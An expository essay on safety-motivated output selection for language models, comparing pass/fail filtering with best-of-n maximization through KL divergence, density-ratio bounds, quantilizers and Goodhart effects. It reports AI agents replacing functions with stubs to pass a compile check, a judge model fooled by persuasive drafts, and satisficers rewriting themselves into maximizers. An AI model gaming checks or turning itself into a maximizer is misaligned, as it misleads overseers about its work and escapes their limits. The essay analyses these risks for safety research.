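# Pass/fail verification as bounded selection, compared with maximizing a graded score

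## Generators, checks and scores

A generator such as a language model, given the same request a hundred times, will produce many different answers, some much better than others. Pass/fail verification and score maximization are two ways to use that variety. Verification keeps an output that meets a standard fixed in advance, while maximization scores every output and keeps the one with the highest score. In their simplest form, both methods leave the generator unchanged and change only which of its outputs people use, but they differ in how large that change can become.

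Take a small programming task. A company wants a function that reads dates the way customers type them ("3 March 2021", "03/03/21") and returns them in one standard format. It has 40 tests, each of which feeds the function an input and compares the result with the right answer. A language model writes the function, and the company can choose a draft in three ways:

1. Take the first draft, whatever it looks like.
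2. Run the tests on each draft as it arrives and stop at the first one that passes all 40.
3. Ask for many drafts, give each a rating from 0 to 100, and keep the top one.

The first option is a draw from the **base distribution**, the probabilities with which the generator produces each output before any selection. Machine learning papers usually call it the reference policy or reference model. Any exact text has a tiny probability, but the company can sample drafts to estimate how often each kind occurs.

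In the second option the test suite acts as a **verifier**, or check, which is a procedure that reads an output and returns only pass or fail. An elegant draft and an ugly one count equally if both pass. Suppose one draft in ten passes. Then the **pass probability**, p, is 1/10. It depends on the model, the task and the check, so an easier task or a laxer test suite would raise it. Drafting until something passes takes 1/p drafts on average, here ten, and the resulting draft is a draw from the **filtered distribution**, which is the base distribution with the failures removed. The passing drafts keep their original proportions, so if one was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat", with a threshold on a reward in place of the date task's tests.

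The third option needs a **graded score**, a number for each output where higher is meant to be better. The score could be running speed or the number of tests passed, but here it is a second model's prediction of how an experienced engineer would rate the code. Drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score is called **best-of-n**. With n = 1, this gives the base distribution. As Beirami and colleagues describe, a larger n raises the score but moves the results further from the base distribution.

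In real projects, attempts may not share a single fixed p. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the agents worked towards passing an existing test suite with a million assertions. When a draft failed, they read the error messages and repaired the code instead of starting again, so each attempt depended on the one before. The project also shows that code can pass a check without doing the intended work. At one stage the agents were told to get every part of the program to compile, a yes/no check, and they did so by replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do nothing. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions to the models that reviewed the code.

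### Measuring how far selection moves the outputs

Comparing the options requires a measure of how far each one departs from simply taking the first draft. The usual one is the **KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler). For a base distribution P and a new distribution Q over outputs y,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the **density ratio**, which is how many times more likely output y is under the new distribution than under the base distribution. KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the new distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

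Beirami and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. A model can output only 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and output 1 has the higher score. Best-of-2 returns 0 only when both draws are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. So the new probabilities are 1/4 for output 0 and 3/4 for output 1, and the density ratios are 0.5 and 1.5. The divergence is

$$\tfrac34\log 1.5+\tfrac14\log 0.5,$$

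which comes to 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats, or 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits. With ten draws, output 0 survives only once in 1,024 times and the divergence is 0.685 nats (0.989 bits). It can never pass log 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly one bit, because once the model always returns 1 there is nowhere further to go.

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when selection makes a rare output far more likely. Suppose selection raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its density ratio is a million, yet it contributes only about 0.014 nats to the divergence. That increase doesn't matter if the output is a typo, but if it is a catastrophe, the average is the wrong measure. Measuring **selection pressure**, which is how far a procedure moves outputs away from the base distribution, therefore requires both the KL divergence and the largest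 density ratio.

### Why distance from the base counts as risk

Moving away from the base distribution is not obviously bad, since the purpose of selection is to improve on the first draft. The case for treating distance as risk rests on unforeseen harms, which the tests do not cover and the rating does not penalize. People may know from long use of the generator that its ordinary outputs seldom do serious damage. If selection makes no output more than ten times likelier, it makes no kind of harm more than ten times likelier either, even a kind nobody has identified.

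Suppose one draft in 1,000 of the date function copies everything customers type into a log file that anyone on the server can read. Suppose also that all these drafts pass, because the tests never open log files, and that the rating model scores them above all others because it favors thorough logging. Taking the first draft carries a 0.1% risk of choosing a leaky one. Drafting until one passes raises the risk to 1%, because one in a hundred passing drafts is leaky, and the risk stays at 1% however many drafts the company is willing to wait for. Best-of-n selects a leaky draft whenever the batch contains one. The chance of that is 1% with ten drafts, about 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

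Beirami and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the divergence from the reference model small. A model that stays near the reference largely keeps the reference's abilities, including those the reward does not measure. People responsible for safety or compliance can also vouch for a system if they know it has not drifted far from a reference they already consider safe.

Distance is a worst-case measure, though, and it often overstates the danger. If the company's check also required all comments to be in French, the outputs would move far from the base but would probably be no more dangerous. The argument also assumes that the base generator can be trusted, since staying close to one that routinely does harm gives no protection.

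### Maximizing, satisficing and quantilizing

Maximizing means choosing the available option with the highest score, and best-of-n approaches this as n grows. This causes problems when the score leaves something out. A standard example is a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, so it has no reason to avoid crashing the market.

**Goodhart's law**, the general form of this worry, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the failure as optimizing a useful metric until further optimization does nothing or does harm. This could happen in the date task, because a rating that is accurate for 999 drafts in 1,000 could still be badly wrong about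 the drafts that a long search ranks highest.

**Satisficing** means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956, but he had set out the idea a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The paper replaces the usual scale of pay-offs with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, and the chooser examines options in turn and takes the first that earns a 1. Drafting until the tests pass follows the same procedure. In Simon's example, someone selling a house might count any offer above 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. One of his replies to the objection that a rational seller prefers 25,000 to 16,000 is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

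Simon wanted a theory of choice that a mind with limited computing power could carry out; he was not thinking about safety. He estimated that sixteen moves in chess allow about 10^24 legal continuations. In two positions he tried, looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. His standard of "good enough" rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but a limit on selection that depends on a fixed standard would change whenever the standard did.

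The definition of satisficing also doesn't specify which acceptable option the chooser takes. An agent that needs only a satisfactory result might build a maximizer to get it, since maximizing is a very effective way to meet a threshold. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that partly addresses this problem. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of her work, presents the **quantilizer**, an agent that ranks the options in a base distribution by score and then picks at random, in base proportions, from the top fraction q. With q = 1/10, the company would rate 1,000 drafts and pick one at random from the best 100. The agent is then unlikely to build a maximizer unless that option was already fairly common in the base distribution. Taylor also showed that the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the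 base distribution.

The filtered distribution shares this feature. It is satisficing with the choice among acceptable options left to the generator's original odds.

### The claim and the doubts about it

The claim to examine is that a pass/fail check limits selection and a graded score does not. If a fraction p of outputs pass, filtering shifts the output distribution by log(1/p) in KL divergence and makes no output more than 1/p times likelier, however long sampling continues. For the date function, with a pass rate of 10%, the shift is 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) and no output becomes more than ten times likelier. For best-of-n, the corresponding figures depend on the choice of n.

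A search using the rating can also stop at ten drafts, and at ten the leaky function was no more common under the rating than under the tests. The protection may therefore come from keeping the search short rather than from the check. A rating also becomes a check once someone sets a passing score, such as 80 out of 100. Much then depends on how they chose that score and whether it gradually rises.

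Developers also use checks as rewards in training. Training changes the generator, so it is unclear whether a result about filtering a fixed distribution still applies. Tests sometimes pass bad programs, and a long search may or may not make these errors more common.

How much the limit rules out depends on the size of p. A factor of ten is reassuring, but on a very hard task the generator might succeed once in a billion attempts, and a billionfold limit rules out very little. If the generator is untrustworthy, even a factor of ten may be too much. On tasks where many drafts pass and some are plainly better than others, a pass mark also leaves out information that a score could supply. This raises the question of how much scoring can be added back before the limit is lost.

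## What one pass/fail check does to a generator

When a company drafts until something passes, the distance between the distribution of accepted drafts and the base distribution depends only on the pass probability. A few lines of algebra prove this, and one more gives a limit on harm, which matters more for safety than the distance.

### Where log(1/p) comes from

Let v(y) be 1 if output y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The pass probability is the total base probability of the outputs that pass:

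$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,v(y).$$

Take one particular draft y that passes. The company ends up with y on draw k if the first k − 1 drafts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and draw k then produces y, which has probability P(y). Adding these chances over every k gives the probability of ending up with y at all:

$$Q(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}P(y)=\frac{P(y)}{p}.$$

The last step uses the series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which sums to 1/p. A draft that fails has Q(y) = 0. So every passing output has the same density ratio, 1/p, which is why the passing drafts keep their original proportions. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over Q, and the average of a constant is the constant:

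$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{y\text{ passes}} Q(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)/p}{P(y)}=\log\frac1p.$$

Each term in the sum over k multiplies a factor that depends only on k by one that depends only on y, so the number of draws carries no information about which passing draft the company gets. A draft that passes on the sixtieth attempt comes from the same distribution as one that passes on the first. (A wait of sixty is evidence that p is lower than the company thought, and a lower p does mean a higher cost.) The limit of 1/p also holds if the company gives up early. If it allows n drafts and uses the last one when none passes, each passing draft becomes (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p times as likely as before, which is below 1/p, and no failing draft becomes likelier.

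### No method that always passes can cost less

Filtering is only one way to get outputs that always pass. The company could also rewrite the prompt, retrain the model or store one good draft and hand it out forever. Let R be the output distribution of any such method. Every output that R produces passes, so for each of them P(y) = p·Q(y), and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

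$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_y R(y)\log\frac{R(y)}{p\,Q(y)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R\,\|\,Q)+\log\frac1p.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So any method that always passes diverges from the base distribution by at least log(1/p), and only the filtered distribution diverges by exactly that much. Suppose the stored draft for the date function had a base probability of one in a billion. Always returning it gives a divergence of 20.7 nats. Passing the tests accounts for 2.3 of these, and preferring one passing draft to all the rest accounts for the other 18.4.

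*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof and treats the filtered distribution as the ideal target for any system that must satisfy a strict requirement. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distribution as the target for a model that writes mathematical proofs, with a proof checker as the verifier. The filtered distribution keeps every correct proof that the base model could have found, including the unusual ones that some theorems may require.

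A method that passes only some of the time can cost less. The least it can pay to reach a pass rate η is

$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{p}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.01, passing half the time takes at least 1.6 nats, passing 90% of the time takes at least 3.8, and passing every time takes at least 4.6. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound for models that learn from their own successes. If a model needs about N attempts to solve a problem once, the number of nats needed to teach it to solve that problem reliably grows with log N, even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

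Applying a check in the wrong place can also move the output further from the generator's original distribution. Suppose a text must not contain the word "malaria". Filtering whole texts makes openings about mosquitoes and disease less common, because they often lead to the word. Blocking the word only when the model is about to write it leaves those openings as common as before and forces an odd continuation. Every text passes under either method, but Kim and colleagues point out that the two methods produce different distributions.

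Kim and colleagues measured a similar gap with Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They required its 30-token texts to include the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of the model's texts did, so the filtered distribution diverges from the model's by log(1/0.0023), or 6.07 nats. They compared filtering with a shortcut that let the model generate freely and added "amazing" as the last token if it was missing. Nearly all of the shortcut's texts were ordinary texts with the word added at the end, and the filtered distribution's divergence from the shortcut's was 6.06 nats, almost the same as its divergence from the original model's.

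They also tried asking the model for a text containing "amazing" and then filtering the results. The word tended to appear early, in generic sentences. A new prompt raises the pass probability by replacing the base distribution, and the limit of 1/p then applies to the prompted model. If the company's confidence comes from long use of the old prompt, that confidence doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

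### Reading the cost from the number of draws

The company may not know p and usually can't calculate it, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible passing texts. The rewind-and-repeat analysis by Beirami and colleagues offers a way around this. Their lemmas give the same distribution and cost as above for any reward threshold, and a pass/fail check is the special case in which the reward takes two values.

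Their estimator uses only M, the number of draws it took to get a pass. The estimate of the cost is the harmonic number

$$H_{M-1}=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1},$$

with H₀ = 0. A pass on the first draw gives an estimate of 0 nats, a pass on the third gives 1.5, a pass on the tenth gives 2.83, and a pass on the hundredth gives 5.18.

A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many runs is exactly log(1/p). To see why, note that the term 1/i enters the sum only if the first i drafts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^i. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

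$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^i}{i}=-\log p,$$

which is the standard series for the logarithm. The more obvious estimate, log M, comes out too low, by about 0.58 nats on average when passes are rare. The harmonic estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats per run when passes are rare, so one run says little. If the company handles 500 different requests, though, it can average the 500 estimates and learn the average cost to within about 0.1 nats, without knowing p for any of them.

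Averaging across requests can hide the ones that deserve the most attention. If half the requests have a pass probability of 1/2 and the other half 1 in 10,000, the average KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is about 5 nats, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 140. On the hard half, the filter can make an output 10,000 times more likely.

Beirami and colleagues also ask how often the selected output beats a fresh draw from the base generator, counting ties as half a win. For rewind-and-repeat, this win rate is 1 − p/2, where p is the probability that a draft passes. If the threshold admits the top tenth of outputs, the win rate is 95%, and rewind-and-repeat uses ten drafts on average. Best-of-10 always uses ten drafts and has the same limit on how much it can favor any output, making it at most ten times more likely, but its win rate is at most 10/11,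 or about 91%.

Best-of-n does better on KL divergence, however. Best-of-10 has a divergence of about 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for the threshold, and in Beirami and colleagues' examples, best-of-n wins more often at the same divergence. Anyone who argues for a pass/fail check on efficiency grounds therefore has to say which measure of selection pressure they are using.

### The limit on harm

The density ratio gives a more direct limit on harm. Let h(y) be the harm that output y would do, with h(y) ≥ 0. Its expected value after filtering is

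$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_y\frac{P(y)\,v(y)}{p}\,h(y)\;\le\;\frac1p\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[h]}{p}.$$

The inequality holds because removing v(y) only adds terms that are zero or positive. The bound doesn't depend on what h is, so it holds for every kind of harm at once. The quantilizer's guarantee has the same form. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that this guarantee depends on the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one.

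The bound depends on harm being non-negative. If a company counts benefits as negative harm, good and bad drafts might cancel out in the base distribution, for a total of zero. A check that rejects the good drafts would then make the total positive, which exceeds any multiple of zero. So the bound applies to gross harm, not to harm minus benefits.

Suppose a company wants a script that moves its customer database to a new server. Only one draft in 100 passes the tests, and one in a million wipes the backups. Keeping only the drafts that pass makes a backup-wiping draft at most 100 times more likely, so the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every backup-wiping draft passes. A limit on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection than this 100-fold limit.

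The filter costs log 100, or 4.6 nats. Now consider an arbitrary policy, meaning any way of choosing outputs, that stays within the same 4.6 nats. To give the catastrophe as much probability as possible, the policy should leave everything else in base proportions, so there are really only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the catastrophe's base probability is δ and its new probability is r, the cost is

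$$r\log\frac r\delta+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\delta}.$$

If δ is one in a million and r = 0.38, the first term is about 4.9 and the second about −0.3, which add up to the 4.6 nats. A policy with the same KL divergence as the filter could therefore wipe the backups 38% of the time.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a general result about how much probability a rare action can gain under a fixed limit on KL divergence or on chi-squared divergence, which averages (density ratio − 1)² over the base distribution. As the action's base probability δ gets smaller, the most probability it can have shrinks only like 1/log(1/δ) under the KL limit, but like √δ under the chi-squared limit, because squaring penalizes very large ratios heavily. Under a fixed cap on the density ratio, it shrinks in proportion to δ.

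The filter's chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, which is 99 when p = 0.01. The table gives the highest possible probability of a catastrophe under the filter, under any policy whose chi-squared divergence is no larger than the filter's, and under any policy whose KL divergence is no larger than the filter's.

| Base probability of catastrophe | Filter, p = 0.01 | Same chi-squared (99) | Same KL (4.6 nats) |
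|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

The bottom two rows show the effect of making the generator safer. If the catastrophe becomes 1,000 times rarer in the base distribution, the worst case under the filter also falls by a factor of 1,000. Under the KL limit, it falls only from 38% to 25%.

The 38% is a worst case, which a policy reaches only by using its whole budget to make the catastrophe more likely. Searching for a high score can do something similar by accident if the catastrophe happens to score highest. Requiring the policy to pass every time doesn't prevent this unless the budget is exactly log(1/p). An always-passing policy's divergence from the base distribution is log(1/p) plus its divergence from the filtered distribution, so if the budget is one nat larger, the policy can use that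 nat to move away from the filtered distribution. If the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the filtered distribution, one nat is enough to raise it to about 16%. The protection comes from choosing among passing outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, and a method can pass the check every time without doing so.

### Repeating and combining checks

Running the same tests a second time adds no further selection. Every output that passed the first run passes again, so the probability of passing the second run is 1, and log 1 = 0.

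For different checks the costs add. If a share p₁ of outputs passes the first check and a share p₂ of the survivors passes the second, the share that passes both is p₁p₂, and

$$\log\frac1{p_1p_2}=\log\frac1{p_1}+\log\frac1{p_2}.$$

The density ratios multiply, and the order of the checks doesn't change the product. This is the chain rule for probabilities, where p₂ is the pass rate among outputs that passed the first check. Take two checks that each pass half of the generator's outputs. If they pass the same half, the log of the combined density ratio is 0.69 nats. If they are independent, it is 1.39 nats. If only 1% of outputs pass both, it is 4.6 nats. For the 40 tests on the date function together, it is 2.3 nats, and splitting them into 80 smaller tests with the same combined verdict would not change that.

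Selection can add up even when no single check is strict. Suppose a company adds twenty checks, and each passes half of what remains. The total is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, and an output's probability can rise by a factor of up to 2²⁰, about a million. The limit then allows a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million to become nearly certain.

With a fixed generator, the company would at least notice, because it would need about a million drafts to find one that passed every check. If it retrained the generator on the survivors after each check, each round would take only about two drafts per success. The total ratio could be just as large, but the company could no longer tell from the waiting time.

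Repeating the check has no further effect only if it always gives the same verdict on the same output. A language model that judges drafts, for example, may approve a draft on one run and reject it on the next. If output y passes with probability s(y), filtering once gives the distribution P(y)s(y)/p. Since s(y) is at most 1, no output becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before.

The actual change may be much smaller. Russo gives an example with two options that the generator picks equally often, one succeeding 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Here p is 1/2, so the limit would allow an option's probability to double. Keeping only successes raises the probability of the better option from 50% to 50.5%, and the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo, who studies training a model to imitate its own successes, takes the example as evidence that this method is conservative.

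Repeating a noisy check removes that caution. Suppose the judge approves ordinary drafts 90% of the time, but one draft in a million contains oddly persuasive text that the judge always approves. One round of judging barely changes the proportions of the two kinds. If the company requires 131 approvals in a row, the persuasive drafts become as common as the ordinary ones among those that pass, and after 200 they make up more than 99%. Repetition turns the yes/no check into a search for the highest score, where the score is the chance of approval. The 1/p limit still holds, but p is now the chance of passing every round, which is about two in a million at 131 rounds.

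Suppose the company filters 1,000 functions, each with a pass probability of 1/10. If each function does its harm independently of the others, the harms add, so the expected total is at most ten times what it would have been without filtering. Some harms need two functions together, such as one that writes a password to a file and another that makes the file public. Filtering can make such a pair up to 100 times as likely, and a harm that needs three functions up to 1,000 times as likely.

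### How filtering differs from satisficing

Simon's satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it meets. If the options are independent draws from a base distribution, the satisficer is a filter, and everything above applies to it. But satisficing doesn't require independent draws. A planner that generates its own options may come to an extreme one first, and it can accept that option every time.

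Suppose a plan meets the standard and has a base probability of one in a million. A satisficer that always chooses this plan makes it a million times more likely, a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base distribution. A filter with p = 0.01 also always produces a plan that meets the standard, but it makes this one only 100 times more likely, a divergence of 4.6 nats.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficing may not be stable. Its example is a satisficer that is content once it expects at least nine paperclips. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it never expects fewer than an otherwise identical satisficer. One way for the satisficer to reach nine is therefore to turn itself into a maximizer, and this is the easier route if the direct plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is easy.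 Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless someone can rule out every version of this move.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down for ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would choose the ten and expect 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

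Other commenters objected that an agent able to choose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Some wanted to put the target inside the agent's goal, so that extra paperclips are worth nothing to it. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer of a capped quantity, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. Another commenter pointed out that even a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets a target of nine, because its expected value is ten.

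The word "want" in Armstrong's title overstates his argument. He shows that becoming a maximizer is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, and that in Sally's case it is the only one. When ordinary plans also meet the target, his argument doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer the drastic plan, but nothing prevents it from choosing that plan. This is reason enough to distrust a design that requires only a "good enough" result.

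A filter has no goal of its own and would gain nothing by rewriting its code. But its outputs can be plans or programs, and a plan to build a maximizer may well pass. Such plans may even pass more reliably than ordinary ones, for the reason Armstrong gives. The filter does limit how often they turn up. If the generator proposes such a plan once in a million outputs and p is 0.01, the filter returns one at most once in 10,000 outputs.

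Sally's game also shows when this limit stops helping. Suppose the filter draws complete strategies and the check requires an expected nine paperclips, so that holding out passes and taking the first prize fails. If one contestant in twenty would normally hold out, the filtered contestant always does, a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the unfiltered distribution. Only the best strategy meets this standard, so filtering, satisficing and maximizing all lead to the same choice.

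The limit also depends on how often the generator produces drastic plans. If one plan in 200 involves building a maximizer and all such plans pass, then with p = 0.01 they make up half of the plans the filter returns.

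## Why a graded score has no natural stopping point

A company that drafts until something passes stops at the first pass, but ratings provide no such stopping point. If the company has rated n drafts and no two ratings are equal, the chance that one more draft beats them all is 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 drafts that chance is about one in a thousand, and it never reaches zero. The company has to stop for some other reason, such as its budget, and the number of drafts it rates determines how far the outputs move from the base distribution.

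### The same number of draws, with a check and with a rating

Suppose the company runs best-of-n on its test suite, scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 and breaking ties at random. The result is the same as drafting up to n times and keeping the last draft if none passes. A passing draft therefore has density ratio s/p, where s = 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance that at least one of the n drafts passes, and a failing draft has (1 − s)/(1 − p). This gives

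$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=s\log\frac sp+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

As n grows, s approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the first approaches log(1/p), the cost of the filtered distribution.

For a rating without ties, picture every possible draft laid out along a line from 0 to 1, worst-rated on the left, each taking up a width equal to its base probability. Sampling a draft is then the same as picking a point u at random on the line. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest right, and that point has density nu^(n−1). If every draft is so improbable that its width is negligible, this density is also the density ratio, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the ratings to n at the top. The divergence is

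$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, as much as the date function's whole test suite adds. The table compares the two for p = 0.1.

| Draws, n | KL, check (nats) | KL, rating (nats) | Largest density ratio, check | Largest density ratio, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
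| 10 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 3.62 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 5.91 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.30 | 12.82 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

At ten draws, the results of using a check and a rating don't differ much, and the check still leaves the company with a failing draft 35% of the time. After 100 draws, more draws barely change the check's result. A company that overestimates how many draws its check needs therefore wastes some computing time but gets the same outputs, whereas the same mistake with a rating changes the outputs.

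### When the cost of a rating also levels off

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers have treated as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. Each real draft occupies an interval on the line. Although nu^(n−1) varies across that interval, a draft has only one probability, so its density ratio is the average over the interval. This averaging can only lower the divergence. In their extreme example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the check formula with p = 1/2 gives its divergence. At n = 1,000, the upper bound for this model is 5.91 nats, while the true divergence is 0.69.

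The formula is very accurate for long outputs. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent drafts are identical, so if that probability is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is inaccurate for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where a model keeps giving the same few answers. Beirami and colleagues found that it was already loose for such questions at about 20 draws.

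If the top-rated draft has probability ε under the base model, the divergence from the base model cannot exceed log(1/ε), which it reaches when best-of-n always returns that draft. If several drafts tie for the top, ε is their combined probability. A pass/fail check is the case where every draft that passes ties for the top. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has only finitely many outputs, so some output always attains the maximum score. Strictly speaking, then, maximizing a score over a language model's outputs always produces a bounded divergence.

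The ceiling can be far too high to reach in practice. Suppose the top-rated date function is 300 tokens (word fragments) long and the model gave each token a probability of one half. The ceiling is then 208 nats, and the company would need about 10^90 drafts to get near it.

The divergence can also level off and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five outputs, in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence settles at about 1.4 nats while the search keeps returning the second-best output. At around 10,000 draws, the best output starts to appear and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. Someone watching the divergence at 500 draws would have concluded that the search was over. With a pass/fail check, the divergence does not rise again after levelling off.

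### Penalizing distance instead of limiting the draws

Instead of fixing n, developers often choose the distribution that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base. The number β is the price of a nat in points of score. The solution has a simple form:

$$Q(y)=\frac{P(y)\,e^{\text{score}(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

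With a check, passing outputs get weight e^(1/β) and failing ones get weight 1, so the density ratio of a passing output is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As β falls to zero with a pass/fail check, the factor multiplying each passing output's probability rises to 1/p and the failing outputs disappear, leaving the filtered distribution. With a graded score, lowering β makes any higher-scoring output more probable relative to a lower-scoring one, and in the limit all the probability goes to the top-scoring output.

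If we replace each draft's rating with the share of drafts it beats, the ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for small β the divergence is about log(1/β) − 1. That is 1.30, 3.61 and 5.91 nats for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while the check with p = 0.1 stays at 2.30 nats for all three. So 1/β behaves much as n did. Lowering β, the penalty per nat, keeps increasing the divergence of the rated outputs, as a longer search does.

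The exponential weights can be far more extreme when ratings are less evenly spread. If almost every draft rates close to 0 and one in a billion rates 1, then setting β = 0.1 makes that rare draft about 22,000 times more likely.

Soft best-of-n combines the two controls by drawing n outputs and then picking one at random with these exponential weights. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very large β gives the same result as drawing a single output. Aminian and colleagues found that this softer selection reduces the damage from a misleading score, especially when the score is poor.

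### What the extra selection buys

More selection is worth having if it buys better outputs. To see when it does, write the score as true value plus error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true value of an output with score u is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V]+\left(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\right)\frac{\operatorname{Var}V}{\operatorname{Var}V+\operatorname{Var}X},$$

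where V is the value and X the error. If the two vary equally, half of every gain in score is real. The best of ten drafts is on average 1.1 standard deviations better than an ordinary draft in true value, the best of 100 is 1.8 better, the best of 1,000 is 2.3 and the best of a million is 3.4. The returns shrink but never turn negative, and a company with a rating like this has no reason except cost to stop.

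Occasional enormous errors change the result. Suppose the rating is exact for 999 drafts in 1,000 and far too high for the other one, by an amount that varies wildly from draft to draft. Once a batch contains such drafts, the one with the largest error is selected, and its true value is on average that of an ordinary draft. Choosing the highest-rated draft now gains 1.5 standard deviations of true value with 10 drafts, 2.3 with 100, 1.2 with 1,000 and nothing with 10,000.

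Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose someone keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to the base level, because an extreme score most likely comes from one extreme error and ordinary value. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, true value grows without limit instead.

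A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose scores average zero and exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 increases the average score by about 10 points or more and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average just as much but adds only 0.0003 nats. Almost every output still comes from the base distribution, so true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call a very high score with no more true value than the base "catastrophic Goodhart". A cap on the density ratio would rule out both changes, because the first makes some outputs ten million times likelier and the second ten trillion times.

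The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but the researchers don't claim that a real optimizer would end up at one. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together. A bounded score, such as a pass/fail score of 0 or 1, also prevents the catastrophe in its strict form. But bounding a score can discard information that matters. If a stock-trading program is rewarded with profits clipped to a fixed range, it has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range.

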